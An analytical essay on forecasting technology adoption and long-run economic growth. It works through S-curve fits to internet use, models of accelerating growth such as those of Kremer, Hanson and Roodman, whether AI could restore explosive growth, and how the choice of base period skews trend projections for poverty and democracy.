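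Comin and Mestieri think that differences in when countries adopted technologies, and in how much they used them, help explain why incomes diverged. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When they put their estimated adoption lags and intensities of use into a model of economic growth, the income gap widened by a factor of 2.9, about three-quarters of the actual increase. Late arrival explained much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and light use explained the divergence in the twentieth. Because poverty can itself reduce technology use, the model assumes that demand for a technology rises in proportion to income, and the findings held up when they relaxed this assumption. The findings still depend on a model, but they give reason not to treat the spread of a technology as a measure of who gains from it.

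Fink and colleagues report that the divergence in intensity has reversed for technologies invented since 1990. These technologies are 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks, and the data measure availability by counting the people who live within range of a signal, whether or not they use it. According to the ITU, 97% of the world's people live within reach of at least a 3G network and 76% use the internet, so at least a fifth of humanity has a signal but isn't online. Mobile subscribers in low-income countries use about a sixth as much data as those in rich ones. In the WIPO estimates that measure actual use, phones and the internet are still below half of the advanced level.

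The World Bank found that internet and mobile phone use are still speeding up, but this finding is also about how many people have the technology, not how much they do with it.

### Modis's ceiling for internet use

In *The end of the internet rush*, Modis (2005) put internet use at 68% in the United States, 45% in Europe and 8% in the rest of the world. He concluded that the boom years had ended everywhere, and that significant growth outside the rich countries was a couple of decades away. He had better data than most people who extrapolate a technology's spread, because the fastest growth in American internet use was over by 2005.

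His ceiling of about 72% makes sense only for the United States. A logistic curve through the American figures for 1995, 2000 and 2005 levels off at 73%, and he can hardly have expected the whole world to reach 72% if he thought poor countries were decades from significant growth. The ceiling would also have been too low for the world, where use is now at 76%.

The FRED series for American internet use stayed between 70% and 75% from 2007 to 2015 and averaged 73%, so Modis's forecast looked excellent for ten years. The series then rose by 11 percentage points in 2016, to 86%, and reached 95% in 2024. The 2016 jump is equivalent to some 35 million people, many of whom had probably been online for years, so it almost certainly reflects a change in measurement. A backtest in 2015 would have supported the forecast, but with figures that were probably too low.

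Modis was more wrong about the rest of the world, where he expected growth to take a couple of decades to begin. It was already well under way by the end of 2012, when 35% of the world's people were online. Even if every European had been online, about a quarter of people outside Europe and the United States would have been too, up from 8% seven years earlier.

### A small fit to early data

Anyone can reproduce the difficulty Modis faced. A logistic curve has three unknowns, so three equally spaced observations $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ determine it exactly. Writing $z_i$ for $1/y_i$, the ceiling is:

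$$L = \frac{z_1 + z_3 - 2z_2}{z_1 z_3 - z_2^2}$$

The next table applies this formula to American internet use. The last column shows how the ceiling changes if the middle observation is wrong by 10%, a modest error for surveys of a new technology.

| Years used | Fitted ceiling | With the middle figure 10% higher, or 10% lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1990, 1994, 1998 | none | 127%, or none |
| 1992, 1995, 1998 | 52% | 43%, or 77% |
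| 1990, 1995, 2000 | 61% | 55%, or 70% |
| 1995, 2000, 2005 | 73% | 70%, or 77% |

A forecaster in 1998 could have found either no ceiling or a ceiling of 52%, depending on which earlier years they picked. In the first row, use grew exactly exponentially, multiplying by 6.2 in each four-year span. Extending that growth to 2002 would have given a forecast of 186% of Americans online.

By 2005 the choice of years and the errors in the data mattered much less, and the estimate had settled in the low to mid-70s, about 20 points too low. More precise data would not have helped much, because the fit assumes that one logistic curve with a fixed ceiling describes the whole process.

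Modis, who had fitted at least 15,000 logistic curves by then, reports in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) that when the data cover half of the curve with errors of 10%, the ceiling is uncertain by 20% either way at a confidence level of 95%. For a ceiling of 72%, that gives an upper limit of 86%, still well short of 95%. His data covered much more than half of the fitted curve, so his expected error should have been smaller.

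Logistic fits tend to come out too low, so Modis makes several with different weights and keeps the highest ceiling. He also says that a logistic forecast holds only under "natural circumstances", meaning the kinds of event that occurred during the years the data cover. If competitors launched strong new products in those years, the forecast still holds when they launch more. A forecaster in 2005 could not have known from this rule whether to count smartphones as natural. They were new products of a familiar kind, but they brought the internet to people who had never owned a computer and did not want one.

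Sandberg and colleagues give a more general reason for doubt. The first people to adopt a technology are often richer, more skilled or keener on gadgets than those who adopt it later. If the groups behave differently, early data contain no information about when the later adopters will join or how many there will be.

Using other knowledge to set the ceiling works better. Asymco's *on the future of the internet and everything* (2014), a post on a technology analyst's blog, compared internet use across countries and found that nearly all followed a roughly logistic path, differing mainly in when they started. The analyst projected that the world would approach saturation between 2030 and 2035. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, drawn through the world figures of 16% in 2005 and 35% in 2012, gives 81% for 2026, compared with an actual figure of 76%. That is a good forecast for 14 years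 ahead, and it was accurate because adoption in some countries had already shown that nearly everyone wants to be online. For a technology with no such forerunners, data on early users can't show how many people will eventually want it.

### Applying the record to AI

A chatbot runs on phones and networks that most people already have, so almost nothing delays its arrival in a new country. ChatGPT reached countries within weeks, while the internet took six years on average. Fink and colleagues report that the United States accounted for more than 70% of worldwide traffic to generative AI services at launch, about 25% a month later and around 20% after that. By mid-2023 ChatGPT alone had roughly 500 million unique users a month, though that count includes people who tried it once out of curiosity.

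*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, relies heavily on the difference between trying a technology and reorganising work around it. It separates the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products, people's first use of those products, and diffusion, in which organisations change their routines, staffing and rules to take advantage of them. Progress can be very fast at the start and slow at the end. Their main example is electricity. Factories saw little gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after the first power stations, because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines to benefit from electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to unfold over decades for similar reasons, with the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous and regulators are strict. They also class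 electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

One objection is that people have adopted AI faster than almost any earlier technology. A survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most of these people used AI rarely, so it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. They add that computers were expensive, whereas anyone can use a chatbot for free.

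Later figures show the same contrast between wide use and light use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, reports that 700 million people a week were using ChatGPT by July 2025, or about a tenth of the world's adults. They sent 18 billion messages a week, fewer than four a day each, and more than 70% of the messages were unrelated to work. Among firms in the European Union with at least ten employees, Eurostat found that 20% used some form of AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. The share was 42% in Denmark and 5% in Romania, although the technology reached both countries at the same time. Eurostat's figure also measures first use, since it counts a firm as a user whether AI runs its warehouse or drafts an occasional email.

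In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the share of ChatGPT users using its more capable reasoning models on a given day had risen from less than 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. The increase came within days of the release of GPT-5, which automatically uses reasoning when a question needs it. Narayanan and Kapoor took the earlier figure of less than 1% as further support for their view, since the models had been available for most of a year. Habit had kept intensity of use low for months, but a change in the product's design raised it within a week, far faster than factory owners in 1900 could update their buildings.

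Narayanan and Kapoor are right to emphasize how intensively people use a technology, and two centuries of adoption records support them. New technologies now reach countries almost at once, but poor countries still don't use them heavily. The records support Narayanan and Kapoor's timescale less strongly. The forty years it took to adopt electric motors is one case, and it involved tearing down factories. Most of the technologies in these studies also needed a person to drive, dial or type, which limited how much anyone could use them. AI agents can work for hours on a single instruction, so the number of working hours in which people use AI will increasingly understate how much work it does. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still applies to how much unattended work institutions such as firms, courts and hospitals will permit.

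In low-income countries, a service that needs the internet can reach at most the 32% of people who are online, while one that works through ordinary phone calls could reach the 57% who own a mobile phone. The ITU reports that in the least developed countries, the median price of a basic mobile data plan is 6.1% of average income, three times the level it considers affordable.

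## Economic growth over centuries and millennia

The adoption records go back two centuries, while estimates of the world's total output go back at least 12,000 years. Income per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, and extending that trend predicts similar growth in the future. But the growth rate of world output has risen over the past 12,000 years, and extending that rise predicts an upheaval within decades.

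### Henry Adams's law of squares

Henry Adams made an early forecast of this kind in 1909. His essay in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* divides the history of thought into phases, each lasting the square root of the previous phase's length in years. Adams dated the mechanical phase, which began with Galileo and Descartes, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase would then last √300 years, or about 17 and a half, followed by a final "ethereal" phase of about four years. Thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. Adams also calculated a later date, 2025, by extending the mechanical phase to 2000, which makes the last two phases 20 years and about four and a half years long.

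Adams got the vertical line by applying the same law to the speed of thought. He gave successive phases the values 6, 36 and 1,296, each the square of the one before. The next value is about 1.7 million, so the line on a graph looks almost vertical at that step.

Adams made up these values and left physicists to find real ones. He thought the extra century made a negligible difference because it lengthened the last phase by only a few months, but it moved the date of the upheaval by 104 years. Still, as Fisher and Severini point out, he had formalised the idea of a technological singularity decades before the mathematician John von Neumann, who usually gets the credit.

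### More people, more ideas

Later forecasters worked from population, which some ancient states had at least tried to count. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to 2,000 years of world population and found that the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. David Roodman, who studied long-run growth for Open Philanthropy, takes the choice of day as a joke in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). The day passed last month. Population growth had peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and later fell by half.

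In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for the long acceleration in economic growth. For most of history people lived close to subsistence, so when a society produced more food, its population soon grew. A larger population also had more ideas, and unlike a plough, an idea can be used by everyone at once. Better technology therefore raised output, which supported more people, who had more ideas.

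A simple version of the model needs only two assumptions. Let $P$ be population and $A$ the level of technology, and let output be $AP^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is below 1 because land is limited. If income per person always returns to a subsistence level $c$, then $AP^{\alpha} = cP$, and population grows $1/(1-\alpha)$ times as fast as technology. If each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, technology grows at a rate $gP$. Putting these together:

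$$\frac{1}{P}\frac{dP}{dt} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}\,P$$

A human population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate, because societies that make contact can copy each other's inventions. By contrast, two bacterial colonies that each double every hour will still double every hour if someone puts them in one dish.

Kremer also compared societies that had long been cut off from one another and found that those with more people at the start tended to advance further. The model explains less about where growth took off, since the industrial revolution began in Britain, which had far fewer people than China or India.

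### How output becomes infinite on a fixed date

Kremer's equation belongs to a family that also covers total output $Y$:

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = sY^{1+B}$$

Dividing by $Y$ gives the growth rate, $sY^B$. If $B = 0$, the growth rate is always $s$ and output follows the ordinary exponential $Y_0e^{st}$. If $B$ is above 0, growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. Separating the variables and integrating from a starting level $Y_0$ gives:

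$$Y_0^{-B} - Y^{-B} = sBt \quad\text{so}\quad Y(t) = \left(Y_0^{-B} - sBt\right)^{-1/B}$$

The bracket shrinks steadily and reaches zero at

$$t^* = \frac{Y_0^{-B}}{sB}$$

at which point output is infinite. Because today's growth rate is $g_0 = sY_0^B$, the wait can also be written as $1/(Bg_0)$. A forecaster needs only the current growth rate and $B$.

Suppose output starts at 1 and is growing by 3% a year, with $B = 0.5$. The wait is 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or just under 67 years.

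| Year | Output if B = 0 | Output if B = 0.5 | Growth rate if B = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3% |
| 20 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 4.3% |
| 40 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 7.5% |
| 60 | 6.0 | 100 | 30% |
| 66 | 7.2 | 10,000 | 300% |

After 20 years the two economies differ by only about 12%. Explosive growth (30% a year or more) begins in year 60, less than seven years before the end.

No real economy can produce an infinite amount. Roodman takes the prediction of infinite output as a sign that something the equation leaves out, such as the time people take to adopt an invention, will start to matter before the predicted date. Output could still become enormous before that happens.

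### Hanson's growth modes

Growth can also speed up in a few jumps. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described two million years of world output as a succession of economies, each growing exponentially at its own rate. A faster economy starts as a tiny part of a slower one and has little effect on total growth until it becomes large.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant |
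|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 150 times as fast as the farming economy. For a third ratio, Hanson compared the hunting economy's growth with that of the largest animal brains, which doubled every 34 million years. If the next growth mode is faster than industry by one of these ratios, the world economy will double every one to two and a half weeks.

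The forecast depends on very little evidence, since only two of the three ratios compare one economy with another. The 6.3-year doubling time for industry also looks doubtful. It implies growth of almost 12% a year, and Hanson had to assume a very slow transition to explain why actual growth was far below that rate. World output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. In his other version, a plain sum of four exponentials, industry doubles every 15 years and the next mode's doubling time could be anywhere from a few weeks to four years.

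Hanson tested both versions by fitting them to data up to 1900. The plain sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and it actually grew 37-fold. The version he preferred predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the arrival of industry 40 years too late. He concluded that his growth rates were more reliable than his dates. His estimates for the date of the next transition ranged from 1963 to 2162, depending on the version and on which earlier mode he took as a guide.

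### Roodman's random histories

Neither Hanson nor von Foerster could say how likely their dates were, because they had no proper account of chance. A plague or a lucky invention affects everything that comes after it, so its effects can't be treated as measurement error around a fixed curve. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, built these shocks into the growth equation itself. In informal terms:

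$$\text{growth rate} = sY^B + \delta + \text{random shock}$$

Here $\delta$ allows for decay, such as the loss of knowledge. Roodman estimated the model from world output since 10,000 BCE and then simulated thousands of alternative histories. In one, the economy takes off by 3000 BCE, and in others it still hasn't by 5000 CE.

His preferred estimate of $B$ is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from output in 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Davidson, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth*, reports that the same model gives a 50% chance of explosive growth by 2043. Other data give other dates:

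| Data used | Median date of infinite output |
|---|---|
| World output since 10,000 BCE | 2047 |
| World output since 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| World output since 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| World output from 10,000 BCE to 2000 | 2031 |
| Another economist's output estimates, 10,000 BCE to 2000 | 2022 |
| World population since 10,000 BCE | 2175 |

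With data up to 2000, the projected date of infinite economic output was 31 years away. With 19 more years of data, it was still 28 years away, so the date had moved 16 years later.

World output grew by about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. At that rate, and with $B$ at 0.55, the formula gives a wait of about 50 years from 2019, so output would reach infinity in the late 2060s. Roodman's median date is only 28 years after 2019, which would have required growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019. His median date therefore depends on growth soon returning to a curve it has fallen well below.

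Roodman found this misfit himself. For each date, he fitted the model to the earlier data and checked where the actual figure fell among the simulated outcomes. If the model were right, the results would be spread evenly across the percentiles. But output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile each time, and the four figures since 1990 were all low. Growth during the industrial revolution was faster than the model predicted, and growth since then has been steadier than it predicted. The model puts the chance of avoiding an explosion at about 1 in 10⁶⁹, but that estimate leaves out the possibility that the model is wrong.

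### The quality of the ancient figures

The evidence for acceleration depends on figures for periods that left few records. Roodman estimates world output in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion, in 1990 dollars, by multiplying a guess of 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400 a year. His population estimates come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who jokingly admitted that they occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

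Researchers who compile such figures put the margin of error at 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. Population estimates seldom differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because scholars have copied and adjusted one another's numbers. Roodman filled gaps in the income data before 1500 by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows world income per person falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the survivors of the Black Death in Europe became richer.

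The figures for earlier periods are less reliable. Hanson took his estimate of half a million people in about 750,000 BCE from a 1984 paper. Roodman checked the calculation and found that the paper's own figures for population density and land area give 9.65 million. If that were right, more people would have been alive then than in 10,000 BCE.

These weaknesses are central to Ben Garfinkel's argument in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, which examines the claim that the growth rate rose along with the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. Using population data up to 1700, he estimated that $B$ was between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, so the data can't rule out ordinary exponential growth before the industrial revolution. He added that the figures were too poor for even this result to mean much.

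In the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, one commenter argued that growth must have sped up at some point. Population grew about fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold in the 10,000 years before the year 1, turning 4 million people into about 50 billion by the time of the Roman Empire. But the commenter also calculated that if population only doubled between the year 1 and 1500, perhaps because the estimate for the year 1 is too low, the earlier growth would be about 100-fold, which is much easier to believe. A modest error in one ancient population estimate can therefore account for most of the apparent acceleration before modern times.

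Roodman tested his result by raising or lowering all his figures in proportion to their uncertainty, and the median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. This addresses the possibility that ancient output was generally higher or lower than he assumed, but not that the shape of the series comes from smoothing by its compilers.

The figures are good enough to show that industrial economies grow much faster than farming ones did, but not whether growth sped up continuously or in a few jumps. Garfinkel leans towards jumps, because foraging, farming and industrial societies seem to have grown for different reasons. Roodman concedes that Garfinkel may be right and that the jumps may all be in the past. But he points out that growth in jumps could still lead to a singularity, as it would in Hanson's model if each new growth mode soon gave way to a faster one.

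### Steady growth and the end of the population feedback

The record since 1820 is shorter but far more reliable, and it shows no acceleration in the growth of income per person in the United States. Other rich countries have mostly grown faster than the United States only while catching up to it. Population growth is also slowing, so forecasters usually expect world economic growth to settle at 2.5% a year or less.

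Roodman thinks steady growth is the real puzzle. The standard model of growth, developed by Robert Solow in the 1950s, produces steady growth by assuming that technology improves at a constant rate, whatever society spends on research. Some economists trace steady growth to steady population growth, but American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s without a matching fall in the growth of income per person. The steadiness is also partly specific to the United States. In Britain, income per person roughly doubled in the nineteenth century and grew fivefold in the twentieth.

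Two changes could explain why growth has stopped accelerating. First, research has become less productive. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that returns to research spending had been falling for most of a century. Second, people no longer have more children as they get richer. The average woman had five children in the early 1950s and two and a half by the late 2010s, so extra output no longer produces the extra people that Kremer's loop requires.

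Roodman's illustrative economy makes it possible to work out what each change does. Its output is

$$Y = A\,K^{0.3}P^{0.3}H^{0.3}$$

where $K$ is capital and $H$ is education and skills. Fixed natural resources account for the missing 0.1. Research improves technology according to $dA/dt = sA^{\varphi}Y$, and a negative $\varphi$ means that each advance makes the next one harder.

If society reinvests output in capital, people and skills, all three grow roughly in step with $Y$. Then $Y$ is proportional to $AY^{0.9}$, and so to $A^{10}$. The growth rate of technology is proportional to $A^{\varphi+9}$, which keeps rising as long as $\varphi$ is above −9. Roodman estimates from Bloom and colleagues' data that $\varphi$ is about −3, so falling research productivity alone would not stop the acceleration.

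If population stays fixed however rich the world becomes, only capital and skills keep up with output, so $Y$ is proportional to $A^{2.5}$ and the growth rate of technology to $A^{\varphi+1.5}$. Acceleration then requires $\varphi$ to be above −1.5, so it does not occur at −3. If $\varphi$ were −0.5, the value Roodman uses in his simulations, growth would have kept accelerating even with a fixed population. On these numbers, the acceleration ends only if population stops growing with output and $\varphi$ also falls, and both have happened. The exponents are only illustrative, but they show how the same theory can fit both a long acceleration and a steady modern economy.

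### Whether AI would restore the feedback

In this example, the acceleration ended because more output no longer led to more workers. AI that could do people's work would change that, since a richer world could build more computers and use them for research. If machines replaced $P$ in Roodman's equation, the threshold would return to −9 and growth would speed up again.

Davidson developed this argument in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on how likely world output was to grow by more than 30% a year before 2100. As Karnofsky summarises it, Davidson considered both the long acceleration and the two centuries of stability, and concluded that "Both explosive growth and stagnation are plausible." Davidson found no good economic reason to dismiss the possibility of transformative AI this century.

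That conclusion is weaker than the one Roodman's dates suggest, but it is better supported because it depends only on the mechanism, in which more researchers produce more ideas, and not on the accuracy of the ancient figures. It also makes explosive growth conditional on a particular kind of AI, so the economic record can't show when such growth will begin.

Karnofsky accepts that the lack of acceleration so far counts against very early dates, and in 2021 it made him sceptical of transformative AI by 2036. But growth statistics would give little warning. A sector that doubles every two years adds about 0.4 percentage points to growth when it makes up 1% of the economy, which is easy to mistake for a good year. About seven years later it makes up 10% and adds 4 points. This assumes that the sector's share of spending rises as its output grows. If its products become very cheap, people may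 spend no more on them than before, and the rest of the economy will hold growth back.

### Bottlenecks

How much the rest of the economy matters depends on whether machines and people are substitutes or complements. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which is high when one input can easily replace the other. Suppose machines supply an amount $M$ of work, people supply an amount $N$, and machine work has a weight of 90% in production:

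$$Y = \left(0.9\,M^{\rho} + 0.1\,N^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

The table holds human work at 1 and increases machine work.

| Machine work | Output, complements (σ = 0.5) | Output, substitutes (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 83 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 816 |

If people and machines are complements, the tenth of the work that needs people becomes a bottleneck, and output never rises above 10, however many machines there are. If they are substitutes, investment in machines can keep output growing with no further improvement in technology.

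Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that transformative AI would make machines substitutes for people rather than complements, because machines could then do every essential task. They expect growth to rise towards 20% to 30% a year, the rate at which computing power has historically improved. Models in which AI takes over only some tasks tend to predict limited gains, but Growiec and Prettner think this reasoning fails once AI also does research, or outperforms people at work of every level of difficulty.

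The top of Growiec and Prettner's forecast range just reaches the threshold for explosive growth. Output never becomes infinite in their forecast, because it grows only as fast as the stock of computers and robots. The forecast also assumes that there will be enough energy and other hardware to run these machines. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that electricity grids, cooling and the limits of chip miniaturisation could all slow growth, though they expect investment to overcome some of these constraints. Roodman simulated a harsher limit by letting economic activity use up natural resources. Output soared, then collapsed almost to zero, partly because the simulated people never changed their behaviour as resources ran out.

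The bottleneck argument is a strong objection to endless growth but a weaker one to a boom. In the example with complements, output can grow tenfold before it reaches its ceiling, which would take almost nine years at 30% a year. If only 1% of the work were left to people, the ceiling would be 100 times the starting level and the boom could last more than 17 years. The size of the boom depends on how much work still needs people, which cannot be inferred from past output.

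## How the choice of base period changes the forecast

A forecaster who looks at economic growth since 1820 expects steady growth, while one who looks at the last 12,000 years expects an upheaval. The start date matters in much shorter records too. People usually measure trends in poverty, democracy and information technology from around 1980, and choosing a different date can change the forecast a lot or even reverse it.

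### Why people start in 1980

Part of the reason is a lack of earlier data. The World Bank's poverty series begins in 1981 because few poor countries ran usable household surveys before then. Most other measures of development have short records too, and the World Bank's *Global Progress* finds only a handful with data back to 1950. Democracy is an exception, because V-Dem's scores, which Our World in Data republishes, go back to 1789. A lack of data therefore doesn't explain starting that series in 1980.

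The start date is also favourable because it falls near the beginning of three upward trends. China began its market reforms at the end of 1978. The third wave of democratization had started in Portugal in 1974, but most of its gains were still to come. IBM introduced its first personal computer in 1981.

By a rough calculation, the global poverty rate fell by about 0.3 percentage points a year between 1950 and 1981 and has fallen by about 0.9 points a year since, so a base period that starts in 1981 shows faster progress than one that starts in 1950. Mahler estimates that 60% of the world's people were poor in 1950. In 1981, 42.7% were poor on the old $1.90 line. That would be about 51% on today's $3.00 line if the rate was about 1.19 times as high as on the old line, as it was in 1990. The slow early decline is uncertain because the figures before 1981 are mostly estimates from economic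 growth.

### Poverty and democracy from different start dates

The simplest projection draws a straight line from the start of the base period to the latest figure and extends it. For poverty, most such lines soon go below zero. A more sensible version assumes that the rate keeps falling by the same percentage each year. If it fell from $H_0$ to $H_1$ over $n$ years, and is 9.8% in 2026, the projection for 25 years later is:

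$$H_{2051} = 9.8\% \times \left(\frac{H_1}{H_0}\right)^{25/n}$$

| Start | Poverty rate, start to end | Fall per year | Straight line, 2051 | Constant percentage fall, 2051 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 60% to 9.8% | 0.66 points, or 2.4% | below zero | 5.4% |
| 1981 | 42.7% to 8.5% | 0.80 points, or 3.7% | below zero | 3.8% |
| 2000 | 27.8% to 8.5% | 0.80 points, or 4.8% | below zero | 2.9% |
| 2015 | 10% to 8.5% | 0.17 points, or 1.8% | 5.6% | 6.2% |

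The 1950 row uses the $3.00 poverty line and ends in 2026. The other rows use the World Bank's older lines and end in 2024. Mixing the lines has little effect on the percentages, because poverty has fallen by about 4.0% a year since 1990 on the $3.00 line and 4.2% on the older ones.

Starting in 2000 gives the lowest projection, because that base period covers the years of fastest progress in China and India. Starting in 2015 gives a projection more than twice as high. Poverty still falls in every row, unlike in Mahler's country-by-country projection of about 15% in 2050, because the world rate hides the composition effect. Reporting the spread across several base periods for the world rate therefore understates the uncertainty.

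The start date can change the direction of the trend for democracy. The next table extends straight lines through the V-Dem Institute's averages of the liberal democracy index. One average weights countries by the size of their economies, which shows how much of the world's economic power democracies hold.

| Average | Start | Index at start | Index in 2025 | Projection for 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
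| By population | 1978 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| By population | 2003 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| By country | 1995 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| By country | 2012 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| By size of economy | 2000 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

These starting points are either peaks or the last years when democracy was at today's level, so they show how much an advocate could shift the forecast by choosing the base period. Starting near 1980 no longer makes democracy's trend look better, but it did in 2003. A forecaster that year could have looked back 25 years, found a rise from 0.27 to 0.39, and projected about 0.50 for 2025. That is nearly twice the actual figure, even though the base period was longer than the forecast period.

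Counting people instead of averaging scores makes the projections more extreme. IntelliNews' *State of global democracy* puts the peak share of people living in democracies at 53.5%, in 2001. Extending a straight line from that peak through 26% in 2025 would leave nobody in a democracy by 2048. India's reclassification explains much of the drop, but V-Dem calculated in its 2025 report that even without India's decline, the population-weighted level of democracy would have fallen back to its 1990 level.

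### When older data help and when they mislead

More years of data give a more precise estimate of a trend, as long as the trend has not changed. If it has changed, the older years bias the estimate towards a rate that no longer applies. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2007) showed that including some data from before a structural break can still improve a forecast, because the gain in precision may outweigh the bias.

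A simple case shows when it pays. Suppose a quantity's yearly changes vary independently around an average, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. That average held for $n_1$ years, then shifted by $\delta$, and the new one has held for $n_2$ years. Estimating the current average from only the recent years gives an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/n_2$. Using all the years gives:

$$\left(\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}\right)^2\delta^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n_1+n_2}$$

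The first term is the squared bias from the old years. The second is the variance, which shrinks as the record gets longer. Comparing the two errors shows that the older data help only if:

$$|\delta| < \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

The world poverty rate fell by 0.96 percentage points a year from 1981 to 2015 and by 0.17 points a year from 2015 to 2024, a slowdown of about 0.8 points. With 34 years of data before the break and nine after it, including the earlier years would improve an estimate of the current pace only if the yearly changes had a standard deviation of more than 2.1 points. They vary far less than that. The largest rise in decades, during the pandemic in 2020, was only about one point. An estimate of the current pace is therefore better without the years before 2015.

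That calculation treats 2015 as a known break. In practice, forecasters find breaks by looking at the data, and even a series with a constant trend will contain stretches that look like a change of pace. Pesaran and Timmermann acknowledge that the trade-off is hard to exploit when the date and size of a break are unknown. Their remedies include testing which window length would have best predicted recent years and combining forecasts from windows of different lengths. The break in the poverty trend is much easier to believe in than one found only by searching the data, because it has a known cause. The fall slowed when China had almost no extremely poor people left.

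None of this helps with a break that hasn't happened yet. If advanced AI changes how fast incomes grow, all the available data come from before the break, and we can't use the formula to predict how large $\delta$ will be.

### Forty-five years contain fewer than two 25-year periods

The years from 1980 to 2025 contain fewer than two separate 25-year periods, so they provide limited evidence for a 25-year forecast. A forecaster could take 21 overlapping periods from them, starting with 1980–2005 and ending with 2000–2025, but each shares 24 of its 25 years with the next. Treating these as 21 independent cases would make the forecast look far more certain than it is.

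In *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions* (2016), Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson developed a way to measure this uncertainty. They summarise a series by its average and a few slow waves, because fast yearly movements carry little information about the distant future. In a record of $T$ years, the waves last $2T$, $T$, $2T/3$ years and so on. With 45 years of data, the first four waves last 90, 45, 30 and 22.5 years. Besides its average, the record therefore holds only about three numbers' worth of information on movements lasting more than 25 years. Even if the long-run average is stable, three numbers estimate variability so roughly that a 95% interval has to extend 3.2 standard errors either side of the forecast, rather than the usual two.

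The average may also drift, and Müller and Watson designed their intervals to allow for that. Suppose growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of two percentage points around a fixed average of 2%. Assuming for simplicity that the forecaster knows the size of this variation, 45 years of data give a 95% interval for average growth over the next 25 years of:

$$2 \pm 1.96 \times 2\sqrt{\frac{1}{45}+\frac{1}{25}} \approx 2 \pm 1.0$$

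After 25 years, the economy would be between 1.3 and 2.1 times its present size. If the underlying average drifts each year by a random step with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, a forecaster who still uses the 45-year average needs an interval of about 2.1 points either side. That interval runs from no growth to an economy 2.7 times as large. Yearly swings ten times the size of the steps would often hide the drift, so the forecaster can't rely on the data to tell which interval is right.

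### Why fast growth in a country seldom lasts

A forecast based on a country's growth over the past decade can be badly wrong about the next. *Good Policy or Good Luck?* (1993), by William Easterly, Michael Kremer and colleagues, compared countries' growth rates from one decade to the next and found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3. Features often credited for growth, such as education and political stability, had correlations of 0.6 to 0.9, so they change too little to explain most of the variation in a country's growth over time. The paper found that shocks, especially changes in the prices of a country's exports and imports, played a large part.

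Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers applied this to China and India in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014). In their longer record, correlations between neighbouring decades were roughly 0.2 to 0.4, and generally weaker for decades further apart. The best forecast for an unusually fast-growing country is therefore much closer to the world average than to its own past. If the spread of growth rates stays the same and the correlation is $r$:

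$$\text{forecast} = \text{world average} + r \times (\text{past growth} - \text{world average})$$

Suppose a country has grown by 8% a year while the average country grew by 2%. With a correlation of 0.3, the forecast is 3.8%. Over 25 years, income would multiply by 6.8 at 8% growth and by 2.5 at 3.8% growth.

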